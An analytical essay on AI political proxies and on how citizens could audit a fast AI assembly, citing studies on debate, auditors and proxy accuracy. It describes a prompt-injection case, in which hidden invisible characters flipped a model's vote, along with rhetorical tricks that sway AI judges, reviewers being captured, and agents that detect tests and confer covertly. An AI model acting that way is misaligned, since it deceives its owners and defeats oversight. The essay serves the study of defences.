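*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their owners. Each agent interviews its owner, keeps notes, and joins debates it thinks it knows enough about. The agents propose joint statements and rank them, and the site publishes the winning statement. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

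Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more than opinions they wrote after interviewing the owner on the topic. On a measure that gives identical texts a score of 1, the average similarity was 0.745 from notes and 0.649 after an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Agents that owners ran outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike. Most likely, agents fill the gaps in what they know about their owners with the models' own opinions. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views.

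Owners could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email pointed them to the opinion most likely to misrepresent them. Only eight of the 91 owners whose agents the site ran ever changed an opinion. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys say that people don't bother to check when the outcome changes nothing, so owners might take more care if their pensions were at stake. They also warn that an interview can shape the view it is meant to record. In their example, a parent leans towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

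Corrections on the site changed what an agent said later, but not what it had already said elsewhere. At s = 1,000, a proxy casts about 960 votes in a week, so an owner who corrected it every Sunday could still regret many of the votes it had already cast. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) suggests that a proxy should ask its owner whenever it isn't confident what the owner wants. But a proxy that was unsure about 1 per cent of the assembly's proposals would ask 500 questions a year.

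The same essay raises the concern that people who let proxies argue for them will forget how to argue for themselves. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that an authoritarian government could monitor and control citizens using the detailed political profiles that proxies need.

### Proposals written to fool a proxy

In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall also describes attacking a proxy of his own. He taught an AI model his views on company governance and asked it about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The model recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. He then hid a message in the proposal, using characters that people can't see, which claimed that large investors supported the proposal and instructed the model to vote for it. The model changed its recommendation to yes. He found this attack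 in about ten minutes, although he says the best models often notice such tricks.

Hall then wrote instructions that made a model imitate ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote. It agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real proposals, but small changes to the instructions noticeably shifted that rate. This model was harder to mislead, but it still switched sides on a proposed report about diversity at Disney when he added a section claiming that major investors considered the subject a priority.

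A member at s = 1,000 could do ten minutes' work of this kind in less than a second. If members had copies of the proxies, they could try thousands of wordings before submitting a proposal. Citizens should therefore deny the assembly access to the proxies. Hall wants AI companies to warn users when a small change in wording reverses a model's advice. A proxy could also judge several independent rewordings of each proposal and abstain if its answers differed.

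Hall thinks a few models could end up handling most votes. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing its outside advisers with an AI system to vote on $7 trillion of clients' assets. If three such systems controlled most shareholder votes, anyone with a proposal would study those three instead of persuading millions of shareholders. Similarly, if all ten million citizens had proxies built on one model, the assembly would only have to persuade that model. Hall advises treating a proxy as one adviser among many and not letting it vote alone.

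### Trying proxies on shareholders first

Mutual funds vote on behalf of millions of small investors while knowing little about what they want. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2 per cent of those eligible did so. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that estimates how likely the investor is to support each proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by the size of each investment. The representatives would report every vote with their reasons, and investors could correct them.

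Even the way a fund adds up the estimates can decide the result. Suppose one investor owns 60 per cent of a fund and has a 40 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, while another owns 40 per cent and has a 90 per cent chance. The weighted total is 60 per cent in favour. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, the total falls to 40 per cent, and the proposal loses.

The proposal's supporters accept that investors might leave everything to their representatives and gradually lose real influence. But most small investors don't vote now, so a proxy could give them more say than they have. This argument is much weaker for citizens, many of whom already vote and so have influence to lose. Shareholder votes are still a good test for proxies, because researchers can compare a proxy's vote with the owner's, and a bad vote on a company report does limited harm.

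### What auditors can check

Auditors don't need to know what any particular citizen wants. An auditing program can add up a budget, compare a new law with every existing one, and list each clause that moves money or changes who may vote. If the assembly writes its reasoning as a formal proof, a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, however clever or dishonest the author. But a valid proof that the pension fund will stay solvent can still reach a false conclusion if one of its assumptions is wrong, for example about the price of hardware.

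Machines can also look for harmful combinations of proposals, which panels of citizens would miss. If each check took one second, a thousand computers could check every pair of the 50,000 proposals in about two weeks. Checking every group of three would take them about 660 years, so members could still hide a scheme by spreading it over forty proposals. Auditors would do better to watch for the effects such a scheme must eventually have, such as a growing flow of money to the same recipients.

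An auditor with no stake in the outcome can be used to check other reviewers. *Beyond Bias* (2026) uses an AI adviser with no ties to companies to look for bias in the advice that firms such as ISS give shareholders. The AI's advice matched ISS's in most cases, so anyone looking for bias could start with the few where they differed.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI critics on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can verify. One model proposed an answer, a second could challenge it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with a critic than when the proposer defended its answer unopposed, and accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the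 judge often repeated the critic's opinion without checking it. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Auditors should therefore give citizens evidence they can check, such as the number of a harmful clause and an example of the harm it would do. Finding that clause might take a subjective century of reading, but a person could confirm the problem in an hour. A warning with such evidence is useful even from an auditor nobody fully trusts. A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to trust, because citizens would have to repeat all the reading to confirm it.

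Suppose 50 of the 50,000 proposals are harmful. Auditors catch 45 of them but also raise false alarms about 1 per cent of the harmless ones, which makes about 545 alarms in total. A single official who spent an hour on each alarm could check them all in about 14 weeks, but nobody would notice the five harmful proposals the auditors had missed.

### Rival advisers before a slow judge

Some disputes can't be settled by spending an hour on one clause. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Half accepted mainstream science on the disease and half were sceptical of it. In some sessions one adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, and in others two advisers argued opposite sides.

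In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report similar experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

| Study | What judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
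| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposing advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposing advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposing advisers, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, people were helped by opposing advisers but not by a single one. When a single adviser in the COVID-19 study argued for the wrong answer, only 49 per cent of the people who had begun with the right answer ended up with it. Groups did better than individuals when their members voted separately, but discussing the question after the debate brought no further gain.

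These judges were still wrong too often to be a strong check on the assembly. In the earlier example, the assembly sends down 80 advances and 20 betrayals. Judges who are right 57.6 per cent of the time would block about 34 of the advances and pass eight or nine of the betrayals. They would do better than both approving everything and rejecting everything only if a betrayal were between about 3 and 5.4 times as bad as a lost advance. If they were right 65.3 per cent of the time, the range would widen to about 2.1 to 7.5 times.

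A skilled adviser can also win with rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, extra length, faulty logic or an early claim meant to stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may work less well. If both advisers used tricks, the effects might partly cancel out. But members of the assembly would have centuries to find more effective ones.

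AI judges cannot easily replace people. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra round of rebuttal nearly made up for using a weaker AI judge, though debaters could still sway that judge. Elasky and colleagues also cite tests of four kinds of oversight, which became less likely to succeed as the system under review grew stronger.

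### What reviewers cannot settle

Researchers could score these judges because they already knew the right answers, but nobody knows the right answer to whether a tenth of the pension budget should go to digital minds.

Reviewers can still narrow the question that citizens must decide. They can work out what the transfer would cost, which pensioners would lose, and whether members' own copies would benefit. Rival advisers can find the first step in the members' reasoning that citizens would dispute, perhaps the claim that a subjective year matters as much as a calendar year. Citizens could then argue about that claim alone, but they would still have to decide whether to accept it.

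A proxy can't decide this for its owner. If it follows the owner's present views, it will reject any value the owner doesn't yet accept, and if it uses its own judgment, it may impose its own values. Hall's students often didn't know what they thought about an issue. Sometimes the AI put into words a principle that felt right to them, and at other times it seemed to be doing their thinking for them. It is hard for the person being helped to tell which is happening, and harder when a proxy has had a subjective century to prepare its explanation.

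A reviewer also can't settle the question by predicting what citizens would endorse after fifty years of study, because, as Low and Duys acknowledge, such a prediction is far from a mandate. *Rapid fire governance*, an essay on redesigning American government for fast AI, also leaves the choice of values to citizens. It predicts that automation will give people much more free time, which they could spend in millions of citizens' assemblies. Citizens could then review more themselves.

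### Who reviews the reviewers

Reviewers fast enough to follow the assembly can go wrong in the same ways as its members. An emulated auditor who spends 1,000 subjective years reading the assembly's arguments may come to agree with them, for good or bad reasons. An AI auditor whose model stays fixed won't change in quite this way, but the notes it keeps can gradually change what it looks for. If it was trained on the same data as the assembly's AI systems, it might share their blind spots from the start.

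The assembly could also capture its reviewers by controlling their budget, offering them something they want or learning how to mislead them. *Rapid fire governance* proposes giving the US Congress as much computing power as the executive, full access to the work of the executive's AI agents, and the power to cut off those agents' computing budget quickly. Citizens would need similar powers over the assembly. Appointing a second set of reviewers to watch the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then watch the second set, and a chain of ever slower reviewers loses information at each step.

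Short terms could limit drift in reviewers, as in officials, if operators started a new copy for each proposal and stopped it once it had reported. *Rapid fire governance* proposes something similar for inspecting AI companies, with auditors that can't leak trade secrets because they keep no memory of a clean inspection. But a reviewer that sees only one proposal can't spot a scheme spread across forty. And if every copy starts out the same, a trick that fools one will also fool the others. The assembly would learn from each attempt, but new reviewers wouldn't know about earlier ones. Citizens could have staff who work at ordinary speed keep a record of past tricks and test new reviewers against it.

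Reviewers from independent sources would be harder to fool all at once. The same essay suggests that AI systems from separate organisations audit one another, so that a fault in one doesn't corrupt the rest. Carro and colleagues offer some support for mixing models. Deliberation raised the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges with varied models and personas from 58 to 64 per cent, but it did not improve panels made up of copies of one model. In the uniform panels, minorities that were right gave way more often than minorities that were wrong, while in the mixed panels the wrong minorities gave way more often.

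But reviewers from different companies aren't necessarily independent. On Habermolt, the outside agents sounded just like the site's own. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful clauses, and half of these are clauses that every reviewer misses. Four reviewers together would miss about 5 per cent, and a hundred would still miss 5 per cent. Citizens would gain more from one reviewer of a different kind, such as a simple accounting program or a human lawyer, than from another ninety-six similar models.

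Giving each reviewer a narrow task also helps. A program that only adds up payments can't form an opinion about digital minds, and a person thinking at ordinary speed can test it on sums with known answers. But somebody must decide which payments count as pension money and which reviewer looks at what. Ordinary-speed officials should assign the work, because if the assembly did, it could leave a gap between the tasks and hide a scheme there.

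*Rapid fire governance* also proposes a "trust relay", in which people audit the first capable AI systems while humans still do much of the work of building them. Those systems then audit their successors. The human audits give the relay a trustworthy start, but people can no longer follow the later audits, so citizens would also have to keep checking the reviewers.

Planted flaws could test a panel of citizens but may work less well on AI reviewers, which may behave differently when they recognise a test. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* reports that some of the political agents in its research detect that they are being tested and confer when they are not supposed to. Citizens could avoid this problem by waiting until the reviewers have reported, then choosing real proposals at random and reading them closely themselves. Like other random audits, these checks would reveal frequent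 failures but would probably miss a single disastrous one.

Citizens can check their proxies in the same way, by voting themselves on a few random proposals and comparing the results. If each of the ten million citizens voted on ten proposals a year, then at s = 1,000 about 2,000 people would vote on every one of the 50,000. A random sample of that size usually comes within about two percentage points of the result of a full vote. The sample could therefore decide most questions without proxies, and citizens could use their machines for advice and auditing instead. At s = 1,000,000, only two people would vote on each proposal. Together, the votes would still show whether proxies were accurate in general, but citizens would have to rely on the proxies for any particular proposal.
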